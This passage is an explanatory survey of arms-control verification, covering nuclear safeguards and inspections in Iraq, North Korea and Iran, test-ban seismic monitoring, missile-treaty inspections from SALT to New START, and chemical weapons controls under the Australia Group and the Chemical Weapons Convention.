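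Japan's Rokkasho plant, under construction for decades, is about this size. The Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building an irresistible terrorist target, experts say* gives its design output as 8 tons of plutonium a year. Japan's electricity companies put it at 6.6 tons, according to the campaign group SRS Watch (2023). At that output, the uncertainty would fall to 66 kg. Greenpeace complained in *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) that safeguards there would miss the loss of tens of kilograms a year. That would be true if inspectors had only the annual accounts.

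One remedy is to balance the material accounts more often. The plant in the example handles about 667 kg a month, so a 1% measurement uncertainty is 6.7 kg. If all 8 kg disappears in a single month, the same alarm rule detects the loss about a third of the time, but it also produces at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years. Monthly accounting would still have difficulty detecting a thief who took less than a kilogram a month, and a scale that always reads slightly low would mislead inspectors every time. The calculation also omits the plutonium still moving through the plant, which is hard to measure.

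Other safeguards make it hard to remove plutonium without leaving evidence, whatever the accounts show. At a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, which ran from 1971 to 1990, inspectors were on duty or on call day and night. They copied readings from chart recorders on 25 tanks. Ehinger and Johnson point out that falsifying several charts consistently would have taken the operator a great deal of effort. Inspectors also learned to rely less on the operator's measurements. When the IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant, at West Valley, New York, in 1969, its inspectors mostly watched the operator's instruments and wrote down the readings. The agency later began sending samples to its own laboratory.

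The Karlsruhe plant also had discrepancies with an ordinary explanation. The operator was filtering samples before analysing them, so nobody measured the plutonium in small undissolved pieces of fuel. Inspectors thought this contributed to the gap between the amount of plutonium that power stations had shipped and the amount that the plant recorded on arrival. Even when such gaps have innocent causes, a dishonest operator could use them to hide the diversion of plutonium.

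It is hard to say how far these measures together raise the 6% in the example. Confidence in them depends on a judgement that a state could not defeat the cameras, seals, tank monitors and resident inspectors at the same time, and on the inspectors knowing that the plant exists.

### Iraq and the search for undeclared sites

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and before 1991 inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. It did this work, along with its centrifuge research, at undeclared sites and in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it also started a crash programme to make one bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors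 uncovered the full programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council gave them much wider powers.

This was a failure of detection. Governments could not respond to a programme whose extent they did not know, and better accounting at the declared sites would have made little difference. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, attributes the failure to the system's focus on declared facilities. When governments negotiated that system around 1970, West Germany, Japan and other countries with large nuclear industries wanted to limit what inspectors saw to protect their commercial secrets. The IAEA could request a *special inspection* outside the declared facilities, but it seldom had the information to justify one.

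In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to close this gap, and in 1997 it adopted the model *Additional Protocol*, which a state can accept in addition to its ordinary safeguards agreement. The state must then report on its uranium mines, nuclear research, centrifuge manufacturing and nuclear exports, even where no enriched uranium or plutonium is present. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there. They also use commercial satellite images and information from national intelligence agencies.

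The IAEA now examines each country as a whole as well as its individual plants, an approach that Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) date to 2004. Analysts work out the routes by which the country could obtain material for a bomb. For instance, it might take used fuel from a declared store, secretly reprocess it at a declared plant and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden workshop. Inspectors then choose where to look along each route.

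If the IAEA finds no sign of hidden material or activity, it can draw its *broader conclusion* that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use. It did so for 75 of 137 states for 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For another 61, it could confirm only that the declared material was in peaceful use, because it was still searching for anything undeclared. A further 31 states had an ordinary safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force, so the IAEA's assurance about them also covered only declared material, as it had in Iraq.

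Baker finds no known major failure where the Additional Protocol was in force. That is encouraging, but states choose whether to accept the protocol, and a government planning a bomb has good reason to refuse. There have also been few known attempts to cheat under it, and a successful one would have gone undetected.

### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under a full safeguards agreement until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors took samples, and the laboratories found signs of at least three operations between 1989 and 1991.

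The method relied on radioactive decay. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, which turns into americium with a half-life of 14.35 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. The ratio of americium to remaining plutonium-241 is about 5% after one year and about 16% after three. A chemist can use this ratio to calculate when the plutonium was last purified, and North Korea's samples gave more than one date.

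The dates did not show how much plutonium North Korea was hiding, so the IAEA asked to visit two sites where it suspected the country kept nuclear waste. It showed its Board American satellite photographs of the sites. In February 1993, the Board called for a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported the case to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

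In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to shut down its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Inspectors had found the discrepancy within months, about fourteen years before the test. By the standard of detecting a violation early enough to respond, the inspections succeeded. Enforcement failed, and it would have been difficult in any case, because China opposed sanctions and an attack on the reactor could have started a war within artillery range of Seoul. The early warning still had some value, since the freeze stopped plutonium production for eight years.

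### Iran, from the 2015 deal to late 2026

An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA then inspected the sites and found that Iran had violated its obligations. Inspectors had at first missed the programme, as they had missed Iraq's, but this time the world learned of it before a war. The IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and several rounds of sanctions followed.

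In 2015, Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Russia, China and Germany. Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, and for fifteen years it would keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. For ten years it would enrich with only about 5,000 centrifuges of its oldest type. It also applied the Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor its centrifuge factories and uranium mills. In return, the other governments lifted sanctions. American officials estimated that the limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

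The limit on enrichment matters because most of the work of reaching weapons-grade uranium comes early. About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, enriching to 3.67% removes about 809 of the other 993 atoms. Reaching 60% removes another 179, and going from there to 90%, the usual level for a weapon, removes four more.

The United States withdrew from the agreement in May 2018. The Trump administration argued that the deal restricted Iran's nuclear programme too little and ignored its missiles and its part in regional conflicts. Some critics also thought that Iran could still build something in secret. IAEA reports showed that Iran still complied at first, according to Wasil and colleagues, but it exceeded the limits as American sanctions tightened. In 2021, it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and started enriching to 60%.

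Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% grew to about 180 kg by the autumn of 2024 and about 410 kg by May 2025. The IAEA put it at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. About 265 kg of that was uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Radio Farda, an American-funded Persian news service, reported that the stock was enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In July 2024, the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, had put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

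Inspectors reported the growth of Iran's declared stockpile every few months, so governments had warning of it, but they could not agree on what to do. The inspectors had also lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, so they could not rule out a hidden plant.

On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on the 13th, but Israel attacked that day and the visit never took place. On 22 June, the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and President Trump claimed that the strikes had completely destroyed the programme. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

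Inspectors regained some access for a time. By November 2025, they had visited almost all the undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones, according to Vindobona's *IAEA Urges Iran* (2025). Another war began on 28 February 2026, with further attacks on nuclear sites. In September 2026, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. As of mid-November, inspectors had recently visited the Bushehr power station but had no access to any other facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA proposed that Iran readmit them step by step.

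The IAEA now says it cannot conclude that Iran has kept its declared material in peaceful use. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly cautions that this is a gap in verification and does not prove that Iran diverted anything. The 440.9 kg is a prewar estimate, and nobody outside Iran can confirm how much is left or where it is. The IAEA also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is.

The strikes damaged enrichment plants that had kept running through years of sanctions, as their supporters can fairly say. But centrifuge halls are much easier to hit than a few hundred kilograms of uranium, which a lorry can carry away. The attacks were a form of enforcement that weakened detection. Other governments may also have concluded that admitting inspectors does not protect a nuclear site from attack, while North Korea, which left the treaty and built bombs, has not suffered such strikes. However,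 Iran had enriched uranium much closer to weapons grade than any ordinary power programme requires.

The Security Council is no closer to agreement. When Grossi briefed it on Iran, Russia and China voted against adopting the agenda, Yeni Şafak reported. The agenda passed with 11 votes in favour because vetoes don't apply to procedural votes, but either country could veto new sanctions.

### The 2026 Review Conference

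The same dispute arose at the NPT members' five-yearly review in New York in April and May 2026. On 22 May, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that the members could not agree on a final document, the third such failure in a row. The last agreed document dates from 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

Viet said several sections had caused difficulties, but he singled out a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded sites. Viet did not put the draft forward for adoption, so no state formally blocked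 it.

Negotiators failed to agree on a text even after removing much of its substance. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported that the latest draft no longer mentioned Iran's "non-compliance" or concern about North Korea's nuclear programme. The draft had also dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

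Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, which also caused the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022. Avoiding these disputes might produce more final documents. But Iran is the treaty's most urgent case of non-compliance, and a review that set it aside would reveal little about whether the treaty is working.

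The treaty and its legal obligations remain in force despite the failure. Members also adopted technical arrangements for the next review, which Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026) places in 2031. A final document would not have opened any Iranian site to inspectors. Viet nevertheless called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". His worry makes sense because most members keep their promise without being forced to, and they may become less willing if the nuclear powers appear to ignore their own promises.

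## Test bans and missile limits shaped by what could be detected

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union needed foreign suppliers for its bombs and missiles, so any limits between them depended on agreement and on each side's ability to catch the other cheating. For most of the Cold War, the two governments limited only what they could observe from a distance.

### The talks of 1958 to 1963

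In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. Explosions in the air were easy to detect because they scatter radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away. This was how the United States had learned of the first Soviet bomb. Underground tests were harder to detect because most of the debris stays trapped, and a tremor is often the only sign at a distance.

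The scientists proposed about 180 monitoring posts around the world, with inspectors visiting the sites of unexplained tremors. They thought the posts could identify most underground explosions down to about five kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT). The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing that autumn. But American measurements from October 1958 showed that underground explosions shook the ground less than the scientists had assumed. A test would therefore resemble a smaller earthquake than expected, and because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, many more of them could be mistaken for tests. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

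By early 1963 the argument had narrowed to the number of inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, while the United States, which had once wanted about 20, asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. As War on the Rocks points out, no technical expert had calculated either one.

An invented example shows how much the difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose that 100 unexplained tremors occur in a year and ten of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test site, three visits have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits have a 53% chance. If better seismology lets them rule out 80 of the earthquakes in advance, three visits among the remaining 20 tremors have an 89% chance. Better instruments, which nobody had in 1963,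 would have improved the chance of detection much more than four extra inspections.

Soviet negotiators accepted that a visit could help when the seismic evidence was unclear, but they wanted visits to be voluntary. They said compulsory visits would amount to espionage. American analysts took this objection seriously. According to a secret American paper from 1963, cited by Coe and Vaynman, access to Soviet territory might reveal targets for a strike on Soviet forces. Moscow was not opposed to inspectors on principle, since in 1959 it had accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica, where it had no such secrets to protect.

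The treaty the three governments signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests, the one kind that would have needed inspectors. The superpowers stopped spreading fallout, a real change after the very large Soviet and American tests of 1961 and 1962. But they went on developing weapons through underground tests, which account for roughly three quarters of all nuclear tests. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

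### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

*Seismic discrimination* means working out from ground vibrations whether an event was an explosion or an earthquake. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, producing strong compression waves, which reach the instruments first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, which produces more sideways shaking and stronger waves along the earth's surface. Seismologists measure an event's magnitude twice, once from the compression waves and once from the surface waves. If the surface-wave magnitude is much lower relative to the compression-wave magnitude than is normal for an earthquake, they suspect an explosion.

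Depth can also identify an earthquake, because nobody can bury a bomb 50 kilometres down. The direction of the first movement helps too, since an explosion pushes the ground away from the source at every station, while an earthquake pushes at some stations and pulls at others.

These methods work well for large events. For small ones, background noise may hide the surface waves, and only the nearest stations may record anything useful. Earthquakes also become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so analysts have to sort more events using weaker evidence.

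Measuring an explosion's size caused a separate quarrel. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s American officials accused Moscow of exceeding the limit. Part of the problem was that the rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada, which raised measured magnitudes by roughly 0.35. Magnitude rises by only about 0.75 for a tenfold increase in yield, so an analyst who ignored the difference would overstate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or nearly three. A lawful test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440. In 1988 each side let the other measure an explosion at its test site, and in 1990 they agreed on detailed rules for checking yields.

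A country violating a test ban can also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In 1966 the United States fired a nuclear device with a yield of 380 tons of TNT in a Mississippi salt cavity left by an earlier explosion, and the seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than normal. But the cavity's volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, and the country has to dig it without anyone noticing the digging or the excavated material.

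### The monitoring network and North Korea's tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground. Its members are building a worldwide network of 337 facilities, and more than 90% of them are operating. The stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, which shares them with every country that has signed.

| Type of station | Planned number | What it picks up |
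|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 (50 primary, 120 auxiliary) | Vibrations in the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80, with 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |

The designers wanted the network to detect a one-kiloton explosion. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs it, told Kommersant that it can now detect a 500-tonne explosion anywhere in the world, about a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. He expects further improvement but says the network will never detect explosions with yields close to zero, because its designers never intended it to.

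North Korea has provided the best trial of the monitoring network so far. It exploded six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017, and the network recorded all of them. The first had a yield of less than a kiloton and took place when the network was little more than half finished, yet more than 20 seismic stations registered it. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon that had leaked from the site. Xenon matters because seismic waves can reveal an explosion but cannot prove that it was nuclear. However, the gas does not always escape. The network found none after the 2009 test, and after the February 2013 test xenon took about 55 days to turn up at Takasaki in Japan.

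This is a good record, though North Korea was not trying to hide. It announced its tests and conducted them at a site analysts were already watching. A government that muffled a small explosion in an unexpected place would be much harder to catch. How much that matters depends on who is cheating. A newcomer probably needs larger explosions to be sure a design works, while an experienced nuclear power might learn something useful from a test well below 500 tonnes.

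The treaty addresses this gap through consultations between governments and, if those fail, an on-site inspection. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that 250 experts rehearsed such an inspection in the Namibian desert in November 2026, after earlier exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan. One team played the inspectors and another the country under suspicion. Inspectors cannot yet carry out a real inspection because the treaty is not in force.

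### A ban that is not yet law

Negotiators in Geneva needed consensus on the test ban treaty and failed to reach it in August 1996. Supporters then took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September. This was an unusual end to such talks, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international federation of doctors against nuclear war.

By late 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it. But it takes effect only when all 44 named states with nuclear weapons or nuclear technology have ratified it, and 35 have. Of the other nine, listed by Kommersant, the United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The ninth, Russia, ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted the same status as the United States. It still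 runs its 32 monitoring facilities and sends their data to Vienna.

States have nevertheless almost stopped testing nuclear weapons. They carried out more than 2,000 tests before 1996. Since then, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested, fewer than a dozen times in total. Monitoring is part of the reason, because a government that tests can expect other countries to know within hours. But the five recognised nuclear powers also had less need to test by 1996. The United States alone had exploded more than 1,000 devices and could use the data in computer simulations. The five powers also had a reason to want a ban, because it would hold back countries with less testing experience.

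This restraint now looks less secure. In 2025, President Trump said that the United States, which last tested in 1992, would resume testing to put itself on an equal footing with Russia and China. He claimed that both were testing in secret. Both denied it, and Moscow warned that it would test if Washington did, as Kommersant reported. Russia's envoy to the IAEA later said it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*. Floyd fears that one major power's test could prompt several others.

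In 2026, American and Chinese officials met quietly to discuss the American allegation, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The monitoring network can rule out a large, ordinary Chinese test but cannot settle a claim about one below its threshold, though site visits might. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* describes informal talks about opening nuclear laboratories to each other. One source said that the Chinese had raised the idea first and that the United States would also discuss visits to test sites. Without the treaty in force, any such visit depends on the host's consent, which is roughly what Moscow proposed in the 1950s.

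### Counting missiles from space

Verification was also an obstacle in missile talks. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing numbers. American negotiators demanded extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused.

The demand arose partly because military missiles looked like space rockets. In 1962, American intelligence analysts could identify the main Soviet space facilities, but they found that the space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. A photograph of a rocket on its pad did not show whether it would carry a satellite or a warhead. Inspectors would have had to visit space centres as well as missile bases to check a freeze.

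American officials were not eager for inspections either. They worried that Soviet visitors would learn about the design of American warheads and the decoys that protected them. A senior official later said that inspections were no more acceptable to Washington than to Moscow. The Soviet Union also had a simpler reason to refuse, since it had fewer missiles and a freeze would have kept it behind.

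Eight years later, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement that involved no inspectors. It froze land-based launchers for long-range missiles at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and set separate limits for submarines. Coe and Vaynman credit the agreement to reconnaissance satellites, which had improved enough for each side to count the other's launchers on its own.

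But the rockets had changed too. By the late 1960s both countries were putting their missiles in concrete silos, often far from any space centre. Space rockets grew larger to lift heavier loads and still took off from open pads at well-known sites. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell the two apart, and they pointed to these physical differences as the reason. The use of silos had made satellite pictures easier to interpret.

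The limits in SALT I also depended on what satellites could see. The 1964 proposal had dealt with missiles, but satellites could not see a missile inside a silo, so SALT I counted silos and submarine launch tubes instead. It did not limit warheads, and both countries responded by continuing the arms race with several warheads on each missile.

They partly corrected this in SALT II, which the two leaders signed in 1979. If a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. Some bombers also had to carry visible features that showed whether they were equipped for cruise missiles. The negotiators had moved beyond relying on what satellites could already see to requiring that weapons look different from one another. The United States never ratified SALT II, though both sides broadly kept to its limits for several years.

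### The scanner at the factory gate

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not verify compliance, because crews could move the lorry-mounted missiles at night.

In the first round of talks, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors might find in the United States, including stealth technology and advanced radar. Critics called the inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet officers into a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether.

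The hardest case was a Soviet plant at Votkinsk. It had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had identical first stages and left the factory in closed canisters. If American inspectors opened every canister, they would learn a great deal about a missile the treaty did not cover. American engineers solved this with an X-ray scanner at the factory exit that measured the second stage, where the two missiles differed, and revealed little else. The Soviets watched it closely and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

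The scanner reduced the risk of espionage, and Soviet politics had also changed. When the Politburo discussed inspections in 1986, the head of the general staff objected that Americans visiting Soviet units in Europe would see how weak and disorganised those units were. The political leaders overruled him. They had concluded that much of the secrecy protected the army from embarrassment and did little for the country's security. By 1987 the Soviets were offering to let inspectors inside missile factories. This was more than Washington wanted, because it would have had to open its own factories too.

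The table sets out the inspections under the INF treaty and New START.

| Treaty | Type of inspection | Number allowed to each side | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | Baseline | Once at each declared site | Check the opening declarations |
| INF | Elimination and close-out | As needed | Watch the destruction of missiles and confirm that sites had closed |
| INF | Short-notice | 20 a year for three years, 15 for the next five, 10 for the last five | Look for banned missiles at declared and former sites |
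| INF | Factory exit | Continuous, at one plant | Check missiles as they left |
| New START | Type One | 10 a year | Count warheads and missiles at active bases |
| New START | Type Two | 8 a year | Check stored and converted weapons, and former bases |

By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF treaty. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile that US intelligence had discovered. Detecting the violation did not save the treaty, because Russia denied the charge and kept the missile, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Baker knows of no major failure of detection under the INF treaty, START I of 1991 or New START, although there were few serious attempts to cheat.

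### New START and the monitoring that is left

New START, signed in 2010, capped deployed warheads and also limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The two sides exchanged lists of their weapons twice a year and gave each missile an identification number. In a Type One inspection, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile at a base carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts opened it and showed them the warheads under covers, so the inspectors could count them without seeing the design.

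Satellites cannot count the warheads on a missile, but inspectors on site could. They checked only a small sample of missiles, but even that was useful. If a country had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten inspections in a year, each of one missile, would have had a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of catching at least one, provided that the inspectors chose missiles at random and the hosts could not swap warheads before the inspectors arrived.

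The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation, objecting to admitting American inspectors to nuclear bases while the United States was helping Ukraine, which had attacked a Russian bomber base with drones. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, but it stopped supplying data that would have helped others check this. *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t* (Albertson, 2026), by a former American official, calls the treaty a "hollow shell" from then until it expired in February 2026.

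Each government now depends largely on its own intelligence, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) notes. Satellites can still be used to count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads on a missile. Both countries have missiles that could carry more warheads than they do now, and adding them is the quickest way to enlarge an arsenal and the hardest to monitor.

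Albertson would build the next treaty around inspections and exchanges of information, with less emphasis on numerical limits. That would restore the measures that are hardest to replace, and governments might accept them more easily than reductions. But Russia stopped the inspections while it still claimed to respect the limits, so inspections may be harder to negotiate than limits.

Weaker interest in a bargain, rather than worse detection, brought down New START. Satellites are far better than they were in 1972. Moscow says Washington never answered its offer to extend the warhead limits by a year, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Moscow also wants future talks to take account of British and French weapons, while Washington wants China included. China has about 600 warheads to America's roughly 5,000, and has long refused to discuss limits while the gap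 is so wide.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). According to the Arms Control Association, Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asks China to stop building, the Chinese ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons in return, which he said would be hard.

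## Chemical weapons: a ban with inspectors inside industry

The governments of 193 countries have promised to do without chemical weapons and to let foreign inspectors into private factories, even though these weapons look like a poor candidate for restraint. Satellites, which can count missile silos, cannot show whether a chemical plant is making pesticide or nerve agent. The two products may need similar equipment and some of the same ingredients. Thousands of plants have that equipment, and no small group of suppliers controls the trade.

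### A ban on use

Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their production or stockpiling. Many governments reserved the right to use gas against a country that used it first or had not joined, so in practice they promised only not to use it first. The Protocol provided no inspectors or penalties.

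Fear of retaliation seems to have mattered more than the promise not to use gas. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of gas and did not use them against one another in battle. But countries did use gas against opponents that could not retaliate with it. Italy, a party to the Geneva Protocol, had used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China.

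Iraq joined the Protocol in 1931. In 1983 it began using mustard gas against Iranian troops, and in 1984 it became the first country known to use a nerve agent in battle. United Nations investigators confirmed the gas attacks in March 1984. The Security Council condemned the use of gas but imposed no sanctions, partly because several of its members did not want Iran to win the war. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed several thousand people. The evidence against Iraq had been public for four years, so better detection would not have prevented the attack.

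### Iraq's suppliers and the Australia Group

Iraq bought most of the ingredients and equipment for its chemical weapons abroad. Its purchasing agency called itself the State Establishment for Pesticide Production, a believable name because farms need pesticides. West German firms supplied equipment for the main complex near Samarra, while companies and traders in the Netherlands, Singapore, India and elsewhere supplied chemicals. The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of a mustard gas ingredient also used in ballpoint-pen ink. In 2005 a Dutch court sentenced him to 15 years in prison for complicity in war crimes.

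After the United Nations finding of 1984, several Western governments began requiring licences to export such precursors, but each drew up its own list. If one country refused to sell a chemical, Iraq could order it from another. Australia therefore invited other exporters to a meeting in Brussels in June 1985, and 15 countries came. The meeting led to the Australia Group, which now has 42 countries and the European Union as members. It works much like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, with common lists of precursors and equipment and similar non-binding rules on refused sales. The lists also cover materials for biological weapons.

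Iraq responded as the buyers of enriched uranium had, by starting to develop its own supply. In the late 1980s it built plants near Fallujah to make precursors, although it still depended on imports for some of them when the Gulf War began in 1991. The controls raised Iraq's costs and may have limited what it could make. They came too late to prevent the use of gas on the battlefield, and they could never have created a chokepoint, because large civilian industries use many of the same chemicals and some sellers were in countries outside the group.

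Some developing countries object that the Australia Group discriminates against them even after they have accepted a full ban and inspections. The complaint has some merit, since the ban's supporters promised not to hamper peaceful trade in chemicals. But exporters have reason to keep checking their customers. In 2014 the British government said chemicals from British firms had probably gone into Syria's nerve-agent programme in the 1980s.

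### What the Convention bans

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It forbids members to develop, make, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires them to declare and destroy any they have. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections.

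The negotiators defined a chemical weapon by its purpose, a rule known as the *general purpose criterion*, because a chemist might have avoided a ban on listed chemicals by inventing a new one. Under Article II, reproduced in the Australian Government's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act* (1994), any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against gas and domestic policing. Chlorine is therefore legal in a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in a barrel dropped from a helicopter. Police may use tear gas on a crowd, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare.

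Inspectors cannot see what a chemical is meant for, so the Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called *schedules*, to guide where they look. Companies must report production above certain yearly amounts. The plant and inspection figures in the table come from the OPCW's report on 2024 (OPCW, 2025), and the last column gives their ratio.

| Category | What it covers | Reporting starts at (per year) | Plants open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average gap between visits |
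|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Agents with almost no peaceful use, such as nerve agents | 100 g, and no country may hold more than 1 tonne | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with some commercial use | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk | 30 tonnes | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

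The production threshold for inspecting a plant is higher than the threshold for reporting. It is ten times the reporting threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals, and 200 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and the other plants.

Each member has a national authority that collects the companies' figures. Britain's is in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Exporting and importing countries both report their trade in listed chemicals, so the OPCW can compare the two reports. Of 807 transfers in 2023 that were large enough to compare, 567 (70%) did not match. Most of the mismatches probably have innocent causes, such as a shipment that left in December and arrived in January. But with so many mismatches, a real diversion would be hard to notice.

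The Convention also restricts trade with countries outside it. Members may not sell these countries Schedule 1 chemicals or, since 2000, Schedule 2 chemicals. They may sell them Schedule 3 chemicals only with a certificate stating the end use. Unlike nuclear export controls, these rules mainly make it expensive for a country with a chemical industry to stay out.

### Why the companies agreed

Chemical companies joined the talks early. American manufacturers advised their government's negotiators from the late 1970s, and firms in several countries opened plants for trial inspections. The companies disliked being associated with poison gas, particularly after the revelations about Iraq. They also saw that inspections were likely, and wanted the rules written by people who had run a chemical plant.

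By 1997, American chemical companies also had a commercial reason to support the Convention. If the United States stayed out, they would lose customers in member countries, and their trade association estimated that as much as $600 million a year in exports was at risk. The association lobbied the Senate to ratify the Convention, and the Senate did so by 74 votes to 26.

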